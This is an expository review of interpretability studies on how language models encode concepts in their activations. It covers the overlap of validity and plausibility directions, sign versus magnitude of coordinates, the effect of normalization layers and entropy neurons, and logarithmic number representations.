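A score can also rise because of a different concept. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* used 1,280 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the conclusion is true. For example, "All canines are cats" and "All canines are dogs" together imply that some dogs are cats, so the argument is valid but its conclusion is implausible.

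Qwen2.5-32B recognized all the valid arguments with plausible conclusions but only 61% of those with implausible ones. It rejected 98% of the invalid arguments with implausible conclusions but only 68% of those with plausible ones. The study's "content effect", the average of these two gaps, was 0.348 for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.213 for Qwen3-14B, where 0 would mean that plausibility made no difference.

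Validity and plausibility also overlap in the activations. The cosine between their directions averaged between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the model and the prompt. The directions for two unrelated concepts had cosines between −0.17 and 0.13 with the validity direction. If the cosine is 0.5, moving an activation by 2 along the plausibility direction moves it by 1 along the validity direction. In the worked example, that would raise the probability of validity from 50% to 88% with no change in the argument's logic.

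The overlap also affects behavior. Adding the plausibility vector to later-layer activations flipped many of the models' validity judgments, and adding the validity vector flipped plausibility judgments. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, a larger cosine was associated with a larger content effect.

Part of the overlap could come from the labels, which were the model's own verdicts. The accuracies above imply that about 70% of the arguments Qwen2.5-32B called valid had plausible conclusions, against about 35% of those it called invalid. The validity direction, which is the difference between the two groups' averages, would therefore include some plausibility. But this can't be the whole explanation. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, Qwen2.5-32B's content effect fell to 0.096, which makes the share of plausible conclusions nearly equal in the two groups. Yet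 across models, the cosines did not differ significantly from those without reasoning.

The researchers then subtracted the average activation in the plausibility task from the average in the validity task and added 1.5 times the difference to activations at one layer. The content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.043 in Qwen3-14B.

### The signs and magnitudes of single coordinates

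If magnitude encoded only confidence, one might expect a network to work fairly well without it. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) tested this on individual coordinates in four language models. They replaced every coordinate of the final hidden state with +1 or −1, according to its sign, and multiplied the result by the matrix that scores the next token. This kept 56–94% of the models' top-5 accuracy, which is how often the right token is among the five highest-scoring. Shuffling the same signs among the coordinates reduced it to 0%. Using only the 800 coordinates with the largest magnitudes worked at least as well as using all of them.

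For single coordinates, this shows that the signs carry much of the information that determines the next token, and that large coordinates matter more than small ones. Small coordinates also have less stable signs. When Nalagatla and colleagues compared a token on its own with the same concept in running text, about 42% of the coordinates changed sign, most of them small. A coordinate's magnitude therefore behaves somewhat like confidence in its sign.

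The projection onto a learned direction can still carry more than presence, because it adds up many coordinates. Suppose a direction has 2,500 coordinates, each +1/50 or −1/50, and an activation's coordinates are all +1 or −1. If 60% of the signs match, the projection is (1,500 − 1,000)/50 = 10. If 80% match, it triples to 30, although every coordinate has the same magnitude. Nalagatla and colleagues themselves use such counts as a graded signal. They scored candidate answers by the share of matching signs and measured the margin between the top two. Keeping only the half of the prompts with the largest margins raised accuracy from 67–80% to 85–100%, depending on the model.

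The researchers also tested activation signs on a small network of the kind in *Toy Models of Superposition*, where the features and their directions are known. Signs alone identified 88–100% of the features that the network represented. But feature values reconstructed from signs explained only 44–70% as much variance as the full activations did. In that network, signs were nearly enough to identify presence, and much of the information about amount was in the magnitudes.

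Nalagatla and colleagues describe magnitude as encoding confidence, but top-5 accuracy can't test this for the next token. Top-5 accuracy depends on which tokens rank highest, not on how far ahead they are, which is what determines confidence. Setting every coordinate to +1 or −1 also gives all activations the same norm, which removes any effect of the neurons that adjust confidence by changing the norm.

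## What normalization layers leave of a vector's length

In a transformer, a normalization layer rescales a token's activation to a standard size before the attention or feed-forward part of a layer uses it. Researchers usually report projections of the raw activation, which neither part receives.

The older kind of normalization layer is LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, give its formula for an activation $x$ with $H$ coordinates:

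$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta, \qquad \mu=\frac{1}{H}\sum_h x_h, \qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{H}\sum_h (x_h-\mu)^2+\epsilon}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the coordinates and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, with a tiny constant $\epsilon$ to prevent division by zero. The network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$ in training, and $\odot$ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. RMSNorm, which the Llama models use, doesn't subtract the mean and has no offset $\beta$:

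$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{H}\sum_h x_h^2+\epsilon}}\odot\gamma$$

Apart from $\epsilon$, the denominator of RMSNorm is the norm of $x$ divided by $\sqrt{H}$. Suppose a neuron in the next part of the network multiplies the normalized vector by its weights $w$. The factor $\gamma$ is the same for every token, so we can fold it into the weights and write $r = \gamma \odot w$. If $d$ is the unit vector that points the same way as $r$, the neuron computes

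$$w \cdot \text{RMSNorm}(x) = \sqrt{H}\,\lVert r \rVert\;\frac{x\cdot d}{\lVert x\rVert}.$$

Only the last fraction varies from token to token. It is the projection divided by the norm, which is the cosine of the angle between the activation and the direction. For LayerNorm, the same formula holds up to a constant after we subtract the mean of $x$'s coordinates from each coordinate.

The activations $p = (2, 2, 1)$ and $q = (8, -4, 1)$ from the first section both have a projection of 3 onto the same direction, but their norms are 3 and 9. With $\gamma$ and $\lVert r \rVert$ equal to 1, a neuron that reads this direction after RMSNorm gets 1.73 for $p$ and 0.58 for $q$.

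Because normalization divides by the activation's norm, a concept's reading falls whenever something else in the activation grows. If the middle layers of a network add information about grammar and topic that doubles the norm without changing the projection onto the anger direction, the next layer's reading of anger halves. All the concepts in one activation share the same divisor, so normalization preserves their relative sizes within a token but not across tokens. The reading also has a ceiling, because a cosine can't exceed 1, which is one reason the effect of adding a direction levels off at high steering strength.

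Normalization also weakens the link between length and presence in the birth-year code, where length encodes presence and angle encodes the year. Suppose (0.8, 0.6) represents a birth year of 1960, and a third coordinate of 2 holds everything else about the token. Doubling the presence of the birth year gives (1.6, 1.2, 2) and raises the norm from 2.24 to 2.83, so after normalization the birth-year part is only 1.58 times as long as before. If the third coordinate were 0, normalization would remove the difference entirely. A layer that reads the normalized vector therefore receives a concept's strength only relative to the rest of the vector. When the rest is large and nearly constant, the norm hardly varies, and the projection after normalization is almost proportional to the raw projection.

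The error in a common shortcut called direct logit attribution shows how much the divisor matters in practice. The shortcut estimates how much an attention head contributes to the next token's score by dividing the head's output by the scale that LayerNorm used for the whole activation, then applying the matrix that produces the scores. This treats the divisor as fixed, although the head's output is part of the vector that determines it. Baroni and colleagues compared the estimate with the actual change in score when they removed the head's output and let LayerNorm recompute the divisor. In GPT-2 Small, the estimates were off by 49% of the average size of the true effect.

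### Why length still matters in a pre-norm transformer

In most current language models, which are pre-norm, each part of a layer normalizes a copy of the residual stream and adds its output to the original, so normalization doesn't rescale the original. Post-norm models such as BERT normalize the stream itself after every addition.

In a pre-norm model, doubling the residual stream vector doesn't change the next sublayer's output, because the normalization layer removes the factor of 2 from the input. But the network adds this output to a vector that is now twice as long, so the output changes the vector's direction less.

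Suppose a residual stream has two coordinates, the first for the topic of the text so far and the second for French. A feed-forward layer that uses RMSNorm receives the same normalized input, $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$, whether the stream is (5, 0), (10, 0) or (20, 0). Suppose its output for this input is (0, 5).

| Stream before | Stream after | Turn | Projection onto French | Projection divided by norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
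| (5, 0) | (5, 5) | 45° | 5 | 0.71 |
| (10, 0) | (10, 5) | 27° | 5 | 0.45 |
| (20, 0) | (20, 5) | 14° | 5 | 0.24 |

Projecting the raw activations onto the French direction would give the same value for all three streams. After normalization, the French component in the next layer's input would be almost three times as large for the first stream as for the third.

Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, point out that a layer can't scale its output to match the norm of each token's residual stream, because normalization has removed that norm from the layer's input. Training can only fit the size of the layer's outputs to the typical norm at that depth, so they have too little effect on tokens with an unusually large norm and too much on tokens with a small one.

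They designed a network without this problem. It keeps the norm as a separate number, removes the part of each layer's output that points along the stream, and rescales the rest so that its effect doesn't depend on the norm. They trained five versions, with 18 to 40 layers and about the same number of parameters, and compared each with an ordinary transformer. The new design had lower training loss every time, and the gain was largest in the deepest network. This fits their diagnosis, but they also gave each layer a learned gate that sets the size of its update, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

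### Norms grow with depth

The norm of the stream tends to grow from layer to layer, because each layer adds a vector and rarely cancels what is there. Figliolia and Millidge work out a simple case. If the embedding has norm 1 and each update is a vector of norm 1 at right angles to the stream, the norm after $l$ updates is

$$\lVert x_l \rVert = \sqrt{1+l}.$$

If the embedding and every update have norm 1, and each update is orthogonal to the embedding and all earlier updates, the 48 updates in a 24-layer model (two per layer) bring the residual stream's norm to 7. The first update turns the stream by 45° and the last by only about 8°. The projection onto the embedding's direction stays at 1, but its share of the norm falls from 1 to 1/7. Real updates often point partly along the stream, which makes the norm grow faster. In the ordinary transformers that Figliolia and Millidge trained, the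 norm reached up to 120 times its value in the new design.

For this reason, raw projections at different layers aren't comparable. If the projection onto an anger direction rises from 5 at layer 10 to 10 at layer 30 while the typical norm also doubles, the anger component is no larger after normalization. Dividing by the average norm at each layer, as Sofroniew and colleagues do when they state steering strengths, corrects for this growth.

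Activation norms differ between tokens at the same layer, most extremely for the first token of a text. In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues found that the first token's norm jumps from about 500 to 3,600 at layer 3 and is typically close to ten times the norm of other tokens. A direction that makes up a tenth of the first token's length can therefore have the same raw projection as one that makes up nearly all of another token's length. Averaging raw activations over a passage, a common step in finding directions, gives the first token far more weight than any other token unless researchers leave it out.

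### Rotation against rescaling

If layers respond mostly to direction, rotating an activation should do more damage than changing its length. A fair test has to keep the two changes equally large. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, did this by fixing the distance $\delta$ between the original activation $h$ and the altered one. To change only the length, they multiplied $h$ by $1 + \delta/\lVert h \rVert$ or $1 - \delta/\lVert h \rVert$, choosing between the two at random. To change only the direction, they rotated $h$ towards a random perpendicular direction by the angle

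$$\theta = \arccos\left(1-\frac{\delta^2}{2\lVert h\rVert^2}\right).$$

For an activation with norm 20 and a displacement of 5, this means either scaling by 0.75 or 1.25, or rotating by about 14°.

They mainly studied Pythia-410M, a LayerNorm model with 24 layers, and changed the activations of every token at each of layers 8 to 15, where activation norms are about 15 to 25. One measure of the damage was the model's loss on 281 Wikipedia sentences, which rises as the model gives the actual next tokens lower probabilities. The other was its accuracy on a grammar test of 200 pairs such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs", meaning the share of pairs in which it gave the correct sentence the higher probability. Without any change, the loss was 4.107 and the accuracy was 89.5%.

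At a displacement of 1, rotation raised the loss by 0.368 and rescaling by only 0.009, which is 42.9 times less before rounding. Larger displacements gave these results:

| Displacement | Rise in loss, rescaled | Rise in loss, rotated | Grammar accuracy, rescaled | Grammar accuracy, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 69.1% | 87.9% |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 56.0% | 77.1% |
| 15 | 4.600 | 7.718 | 53.5% | 67.4% |

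On the grammar test the order is reversed. At a displacement of 5, rescaling cost 20.4 percentage points and rotation 1.6.

LayerNorm by itself explains much of the difference in loss at small displacements. The layer after a rescaled activation gets exactly the same input as before, so rescaling can only do harm later, by altering how much the next updates change the stream's direction. At the largest displacements the ratio is uninformative because rotation has already destroyed almost all of the model's ability to predict. A rise of 7.7 brings the loss to about 11.8, which is worse than the 10.8 that results from giving each of the model's roughly 50,000 tokens the same probability.

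Vardhan and Teja studied how damage spreads through a model when its activation vectors are rotated or rescaled. They stored the attention outputs from an undisturbed run and inserted them into a disturbed one, which recovered 28.4% of the loss from rotation and 15.2% of the loss from rescaling. Inserting stored LayerNorm outputs instead recovered 13.7% for rotation and 29.9% for rescaling. They conclude that direction matters mostly for attention and that length acts partly through LayerNorm.

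The repairs leave about 70% of each kind of damage unexplained. They also overlap. Attention takes its input from LayerNorm, so restoring a layer's LayerNorm outputs also restores its attention. Rotation did about five times as much damage as rescaling in these runs, so the same percentage is a much larger amount of damage for rotation. The LayerNorm repair reduced the loss by 0.49 for rotation and by 0.20 for rescaling.

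Pythia-1.4B gave a similar pattern, with an even larger gap in loss between rotation and rescaling. OPT-1.3B, another LayerNorm model, also had this gap, but the attention repair recovered more of the damage from rescaling (34.4%) than from rotation (27.0%). In TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm, rescaling did about five times more damage to the loss than rotation at small displacements.

Vardhan and Teja suspect that the normalization layer causes this reversal. The formulas give little reason to expect this, since RMSNorm cancels a change of length just as LayerNorm does. TinyLlama also differs from Pythia in many other ways, and a displacement of 2 would be a far bigger change in a model with short activations than in one with long ones.

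Evidence from other RMSNorm models suggests that the normalization layer is not the cause. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, tested ten instruction-tuned models from families that use RMSNorm, including Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen. Guda set aside the direction of the token the model was about to predict and up to 28 directions in which activations differed most between prompts. About an eighth of the way through the network, Guda altered the remaining thousands of dimensions in one of two ways. The first shuffled the coordinates and randomly flipped some of their signs, which destroys the direction but preserves the length. The second halved the length and preserved the direction.

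After the scrambling, only 6.1% of the models' answers were identical to the originals, compared with 38.8% after the halving. Scrambling changed more answers than halving in all ten models. Most of the changed answers were still coherent. The KL divergence, which measures how far the next-token probabilities moved, was 2.846 for scrambling and 0.047 for halving.

Guda's two treatments differ in size, unlike those of Vardhan and Teja. Scrambling makes a vector almost perpendicular to the original, which moves it by about 1.41 times its original length, while halving moves it by 0.5 times. If the effect grew with the square of the distance, as it does for small changes, scrambling would do about 8 times as much damage as halving. The measured ratio is 60, so size alone probably doesn't account for it. Neither experiment explains why TinyLlama is an exception.

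### Does the norm encode syntax?

To explain why rescaling hurts grammar, Vardhan and Teja propose that the norm encodes parse depth, the number of steps between a word and the root of the sentence's grammatical tree. They found that tokens deeper in the tree had longer activations, with a correlation of 0.142 and a p-value below $10^{-45}$.

A correlation of 0.142 means that parse depth accounts for about 2% of the variation in norm. The p-value is tiny because the 281 sentences contain roughly 12,000 tokens, enough to distinguish even a weak correlation from zero. The p-value does not show whether the model uses the relationship.

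As further support, they report that rescaling cut the correlation to 0.036, while rotation left it at 0.126. But rescaling changes the norms at random, which would weaken their correlation with anything, and rotation preserves them by design, so the same result would appear even if the norm had no role in grammar.

Their own probes also suggest that the norm holds little grammatical information in the layers where they intervened. They trained classifiers to recognize a token's part of speech, a task where guessing gives 16.7% accuracy. At layers 8, 12 and 16, classifiers given only the norm reached 18.8% to 19.7%, while those given only the direction reached 79.1% to 82.6%. These results don't refute the proposal, because part of speech isn't the same as depth in the tree, but they leave it with little support.

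Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*. They trained structural probes on GPT-2 activations twice, once on the raw vectors and once after LayerNorm. A structural probe applies a linear map to the activations of a sentence's words so that the squared distance between two mapped activations approximates the number of steps between the words in the syntax tree. The probe's score is the share of the tree's connections that it recovers.

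A linear probe can reproduce most of what LayerNorm does. The offset $\beta$ cancels when the probe subtracts one word's vector from another's, and subtracting the mean and multiplying by $\gamma$ are linear operations that are the same for every token. The only step it can't reproduce is the division by $\sigma$, because $\sigma$ differs between tokens. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of length.

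The best score was 0.7755 on raw activations and 0.7741 on normalized ones. Averaged over all depths, the difference was 0.005, and it exceeded 0.015 only near the end of the network, where the norms of the raw activations grow sharply. So discarding the lengths of GPT-2's activations removes little of the readable information about sentence structure.

The drop in grammar accuracy in Pythia needs another explanation, and the two-coordinate example offers one. Shrinking the stream reduces the weight of what earlier layers wrote relative to what later layers add, and stretching it increases that weight. What earlier layers wrote may include whether the subject was singular or plural, so either change could alter a close choice between "run" and "runs" even if the norm encodes nothing about grammar. No experiment here tests this directly.

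### Neurons that use length to lower confidence

A network clearly uses the length of its activations in one place. After the last layer, the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by the matrix that produces the next-token scores. A larger norm before this normalization makes all the scores smaller and the probabilities more even.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) showed that some neurons affect the output through this rescaling. Earlier researchers had noticed neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 with very large output weights and hardly any direct effect on the scores. They called them entropy neurons, after the measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. These neurons write almost entirely into directions that the score matrix maps to nearly zero, which make up about a dozen of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2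 Small. Anything the neurons add there changes the scores only when the normalization layer divides the whole vector by its increased length.

Suppose the final activation has a norm of 10, and the scores of the three most likely tokens are 4, 2 and 0. If no other tokens matter, their probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. An entropy neuron adds a vector of length 17.3 in one of the ignored directions, at right angles to the activation. The norm rises to $\sqrt{10^2 + 17.3^2} = 20$, so the scores halve to 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The order of the tokens hasn't changed, but the model is less confident.

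Stolfo and colleagues tested the mechanism by setting a neuron to its average value and measuring how much the loss changed, first with normal normalization and then with the divisor held fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, holding the divisor fixed made no significant difference. For six entropy neurons, it removed a large part of the effect on the loss, and in some cases most of it. They also found entropy neurons in LLaMA2 7B, where the final normalization is RMSNorm.

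One neuron in GPT-2 Small uses this mechanism to lower the model's confidence. When a passage of 100 tokens appears twice in a row, the model's predictions become very confident the second time, because it can copy the continuation. Limiting the neuron to its average activation from the first passage made these predictions even more confident, reducing their entropy by up to 70%. On ordinary text, the neuron made correct predictions slightly worse but prevented very high losses when the model was confident and wrong.

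This limits how well a raw projection at the last layer predicts a model's output. When an entropy neuron becomes active, the raw projection onto the direction for the token "Paris" stays the same, while the probability of "Paris" falls. Only the projection divided by the norm reflects the change.

Baroni and colleagues tested the same mechanism by removing normalization from trained models. They replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a constant, its average over many tokens, so that the layer no longer responded to the length of an individual activation. Replacing every layer at once ruined the models, so they replaced one at a time and trained the model a little between steps, with an extra penalty for activations of unequal size. This procedure worked for all four GPT-2 models, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. On a filtered collection of texts, the modified models'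 loss was 0.03 to 0.1 higher than that of the best comparison model.

The entropy neurons stopped working in the version of GPT-2 Medium without LayerNorm. Setting any of the three strongest to its average value raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in this one. The version without LayerNorm was also overconfident. The average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its expected calibration error rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. Baroni and colleagues think that the loss of three neurons can't explain all of this, and that other parts of the network may also work poorly when activations vary in length.

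The retrained networks had activations of much more even length. The first token's norm, for example, stayed between about 300 and 500 at every layer. The small rise in loss therefore shows that GPT-2 can perform nearly as well with activations of roughly equal length. It doesn't show that a transformer can ignore large differences in length.

The relation between length and confidence also depends on how the network computes its scores. In Figliolia and Millidge's design, a token's score is the cosine between the final activation and the token's vector, multiplied by the norm that has built up over the layers. A longer final vector makes the prediction sharper in this design, whereas in GPT-2 the extra length from an entropy neuron makes it flatter.

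## The size of written numbers

The size of a written number is the easiest scalar value to check, because the true value is in the text. If a projection is meant to represent the number 570, we can measure how far off it is, whereas we have no exact value for how angry a review is.

### Reading a size from the last token

Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, two open-weight models that several of these studies use, give each digit its own token. An activation depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so the activation at the "7" of 570 can't reflect whether another digit follows. Researchers therefore read the activation at the number's last token. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) showed in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* that activations at the earlier digits encode partial values. In a number that begins 1234, a probe can read 12 at the second digit and 123 at the third.

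The probe is a linear regression. For numbers $n_i$ with activations $x_i$, Zhu and colleagues looked for the weights $w$ and offset $b$ that minimize

$$\sum_i \left(\log_2 n_i - w\cdot x_i - b\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2.$$

The second term penalizes large weights, which makes this a ridge regression. The predicted number is $2^{\,w\cdot x+b}$, so each increase of 1 in the score doubles the prediction.

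A projection that spaces numbers evenly can't also space their logarithms evenly. Going from 10 to 20 and going from 510 to 520 both add 10, but on a base-2 logarithmic scale the first is a step of 1 and the second is a step of only 0.028.

Zhu and colleagues used the logarithm as the regression target because their numbers ranged from 2 to 10 digits. If the target were the number itself, a 1% error on 5 billion would be an error of 50 million, and reducing it would make the regression less accurate on small numbers. With a logarithmic target, a 1% error counts the same at every size.

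In two Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B, the probes had a high $R^2$ (the share of variation in the target that the predictions explain) at every layer, including the first, but fewer than half of the predictions were within 1% of the true number at any layer. In the first layer of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, predictions for numbers of the same length fell into horizontal bands, so the probe was mostly detecting the number of digits. By layer 10 the predictions were close to the true values, and by layer 30 they were noisier again.

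Digit count alone can produce a very high $R^2$ on data like this. Suppose the numbers of each length, from 2 to 10 digits, are equally common and evenly spread. A probe that used only the length, and predicted the typical size for that length, would have an $R^2$ of about 0.99 but a median error of about 58%. Error size is therefore a better guide than $R^2$ to whether a probe has found more than the length.

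Zhu and colleagues tested whether probes rely only on digit count by also training probes to predict a random third number, which never appeared in the question but had as many digits as the two that did. A probe can learn only the rough size of this number, from the length of the other two. Probes for the numbers that did appear had smaller errors throughout, so the activations contain more than the digit count.

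### One size in two notations

Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, applied the same kind of probe to questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" They generated 11,200 of these and tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A probe trained on both notations at the best layer of Mistral 7B had a median error of 2.3% on new questions, compared with 58% for a probe that uses only the length.

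The median error on numbers from scientific papers was 19.06%, and the $R^2$ was only 0.51. Half of the predictions were within 19%, but some must have been far off, because the size of the worst errors affects $R^2$ but not the median. One reason may be that the researchers had only 4,000 training examples for activations with 4,096 coordinates. Yuchi and colleagues suspect that numbers in papers play many roles and that the model stores them in different parts of activation space.

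Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, placed the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about quantity, order, arithmetic and other topics, and compared the activations. After they shifted, rotated and rescaled one topic's activations to fit another's, the numbers had almost the same layout, with an average mismatch of 0.010, compared with at least 0.077 when they shuffled the numbers. But in a math-trained version of Qwen2.5, the main directions for one topic usually captured less than a fifth of the variation in another. Digits and number words also occupied separate regions in the models they plotted. A direction that puts the numbers in order in one context may therefore fail to do so in another, even though the numbers have nearly the same layout in both.

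Yuchi and colleagues also found that probes transferred poorly between notations. A probe trained on decimals had an $R^2$ of 0.56 on scientific notation, and a probe trained on scientific notation had an $R^2$ of 0.34 on decimals. The probe trained on both had an $R^2$ above 0.998, but this doesn't show that the model has a single size direction, because one probe can combine two separate codes. If the model stored the size of decimals along one direction and the size of numbers in scientific notation along another at right angles to it, the sum of the two directions would give the correct size for both. Whether the model uses one direction or two, a projection can be reliably converted to a size only for the notations in the probe's training data. A score of 9.2 might correctly mean 588 for a decimal and be badly wrong for a number in scientific notation.

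The researchers then trained a logistic probe on the last token of the question to predict which number was larger. It was right 93.5% to 98.9% of the time, depending on the model. Predicting the two sizes separately and comparing them worked less well. In every model, accuracy dropped when the numbers were within a factor of 2 of each other, and it fell to chance when they were within about 15%. A regression that predicted the logarithm of the ratio, also from the last token, did better than the separate predictions in every model. By the end of the question, the activation apparently encodes which number is larger and roughly by what ratio.

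But when Yuchi and colleagues asked the seven models which number was larger, they answered correctly only 50% to 70% of the time. GPT-4.1, a larger OpenAI model, reached 94%. Part of the problem was the format of the prompt, which contained one worked example. Llama 2 always chose the position, first or second, that the right answer had occupied in that example. All the models improved with more examples, up to about five, so their failure with one example is weak evidence about what their activations contain.

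Finetuning on the task raised the average accuracy from 57.3% to 91.6%. Adding the comparison probe's loss to the training objective, at a layer 90% of the way through the network, raised it to 94.8%, removing 38% of the remaining errors. Mistral 7B improved from 95.7% to 99.3%, while Llama 3.1 8B got slightly worse.

Yuchi and colleagues conclude that better internal knowledge causes better answers, but their experiment supports a narrower claim, because the added loss rewards the same judgment the model has to state in its answer. Adding the size probes' loss didn't help, which they attribute to the sizes already being accurate. They acknowledge that they never changed the activations directly to see whether the answers changed too.

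### Logarithmic or linear spacing

A probe trained on $\log_2 n$ can show that the logarithm is readable, but not that the model spaces numbers logarithmically. The same activations may also contain $n$ itself. Suppose a network stored each number in two coordinates, $10\log_{10} n$ and $n/1000$:

| Number | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.1 |
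| 1,000 | 30 | 1 |

A linear probe could recover both the number and its logarithm exactly, by multiplying the second coordinate by 1,000 or dividing the first by 10. Distances between these activations, however, closely follow the logarithm, because the first coordinate varies much more than the second. The distance from 10 to 100 is 10.00, and the distance from 100 to 1,000 is 10.04.

Researchers disagree about whether language models represent numbers linearly or logarithmically. *Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) argued for logarithmic spacing. It used principal component analysis (PCA), which needs no labels, to find the direction along which activations vary most. It then projected the activations for numbers near successive powers of ten onto that direction and measured how the gaps between the groups grew. Each gap would be ten times the previous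 one on a linear scale, and all the gaps would be equal on a logarithmic scale.

The growth factor was 1.05 in Mistral 7B, which is almost exactly logarithmic, and 0.83 in Llama 2 7B, which is even more compressed. It was 0.54 in Pythia 2.8B and 1.33 in a small Llama 3.2 model. With a method that uses the numbers themselves as labels, the factor rose to 2.62 in Llama 2 and 14.87 in Mistral, though the Mistral estimate was very uncertain. The activations came from the same models, but using the labels shifted the direction towards one on which the numbers looked more evenly spaced.

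Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, avoided choosing a direction altogether by measuring distances between whole activations. He put 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 into five sentences each and averaged the activations for each number. At each layer, he computed the distance $d$ between every pair of numbers, 325 distances in all, and tested how well two formulas fit them:

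$$d = a + b\,|n_1-n_2| \qquad\text{and}\qquad d = a + b\,|\log n_1-\log n_2|.$$

Under the first formula, 1,000 should be much farther from 100 than 100 is from 10, while under the second the two distances should be equal.

At the layers of Llama 3 8B where the fit was best, the logarithmic formula had an $R^2$ of 0.83 to 0.88, compared with 0.14 to 0.32 for the linear formula. The logarithmic formula also fit better at all 16 later layers of both Llama and Mistral, whether distance was measured by angle or in a straight line. It did so too for 19 durations between a second and a year and 14 lengths between a meter and 1,000 kilometers. The 325 distances come from only 26 numbers and so aren't independent. Cacioli therefore tested significance by shuffling the numbers 10,000 times and recomputing the fit. In Qwen2.5 7B, which he added later, the logarithmic formula again fit better, but its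 $R^2$ was at most 0.54 across the middle layers.

The results of AlQuabeh and colleagues and of Zhu and colleagues don't conflict. AlQuabeh and colleagues found that the overall geometry is logarithmic, and Zhu and colleagues trained every probe on $\log_2 n$. "Linearly" in the title of the Zhu paper means that a linear function of the activation gives the logarithm of the number, as one would expect from a logarithmic code. Cacioli mistakenly describes Zhu and colleagues as having found that a linear target fit better than a logarithmic one, and he reconciles the two results by saying that they measured different things. He argues that the overall geometry is logarithmic, but that linear probes still work because a logarithmic curve is smooth and always rising, and so close enough to a straight line.

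### How much of the size is digit count

A logarithmic code for numbers is hard to distinguish from a code for their length, because the number of digits is the base-10 logarithm rounded down, plus one. AlQuabeh and colleagues tested random letter strings as long as their numbers. The strings lined up by length in Pythia but not in GPT-2 Large. In Pythia, the gaps had a growth factor of 0.53, compared with 0.54 for numbers, so length alone could produce nearly the same compressed number line in at least one model.

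Cacioli estimated how much of the variation in his distance data each factor explains beyond the other. Size on the logarithmic scale accounted for 55% to 63%, and digit count for 8% to 15%. In a follow-up, *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026), he looked for a sudden jump where a digit is added. On a logarithmic scale, 9 and 10 are slightly closer together than 8 and 9, but in all six models he tested, the distance between the activations for 9 and 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times the average distance between other neighboring numbers. He found no such jump at 15.

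Adding a fixed bonus for pairs on opposite sides of 10 explained another 5% to 27% of the variation, depending on the model. The jump also appeared in Llama 3, where 9 and 10 are each a single token, so a change in the number of tokens can't be the only cause. There was no jump between cold and hot temperatures, a boundary in meaning that doesn't change how the number is written.

In the same study, the smooth logarithmic pattern was much weaker over a short range. Among numbers from 70 to 130, the rank correlation between distance and logarithmic difference was at best 0.14 in Mistral and 0.44 in the instruction-tuned Llama 3. Accounting for the extra digit at 100 raised these to 0.32 and 0.68. The projection onto a size direction could rise reliably with size over three powers of ten and still be a poor guide to whether 84 is larger than 79.

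The usual explanation for logarithmic spacing is that small numbers appear more often in text. If each number takes up space in proportion to its frequency, and that frequency falls as $1/n$, then the position of $n$ is the running total of $1/n$, which grows like $\log n$. Cacioli counted six million whole numbers in web documents and found that frequency fell as $n^{-0.77}$. The running total then grows like $n^{0.23}$, which would make the step from 100 to 1,000 about 1.7 times as long as the step from 10 to 100. The distances he measured were more compressed, with a fitted exponent of about 0.01. He considers the frequencies consistent with the explanation but not proof of it, since nobody trained a model on text with different number frequencies.

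Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, found single neurons that tracked the size of numbers in all 17 models they tested. When they ranked neurons by linear correlation with size, they found only those whose activation rises or falls steadily as numbers get larger. When they allowed for curved responses, they also found neurons that respond most to a particular size. A high activation in one of these neurons means that the number is close to that size, but a low activation could mean that it is either smaller or larger.

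### Why 26 numbers can't validate a probe

Comparing distances can show that the activations have a logarithmic layout, but not which direction to change in an intervention. To find that direction, Cacioli trained a ridge regression on the 26 averaged activations, each with 4,096 coordinates. It had an $R^2$ of 1.0 at every layer, which is almost guaranteed because the regression has 4,097 parameters and only 26 equations to satisfy. Unless the activations happen to be linearly dependent, it can match any 26 targets, including random ones.

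A smaller example shows why the resulting direction is arbitrary. Suppose the numbers 10 and 3 have the activations (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1). The weights (10, 3, 0) and (0, −2, 5) both give exactly 10 and 3, but for a third activation, (1, 1, 0), the first set predicts 13 and the second predicts −2. Ridge regression chooses between them by penalizing large weights, but a network need not store size along the direction with the smallest weights.

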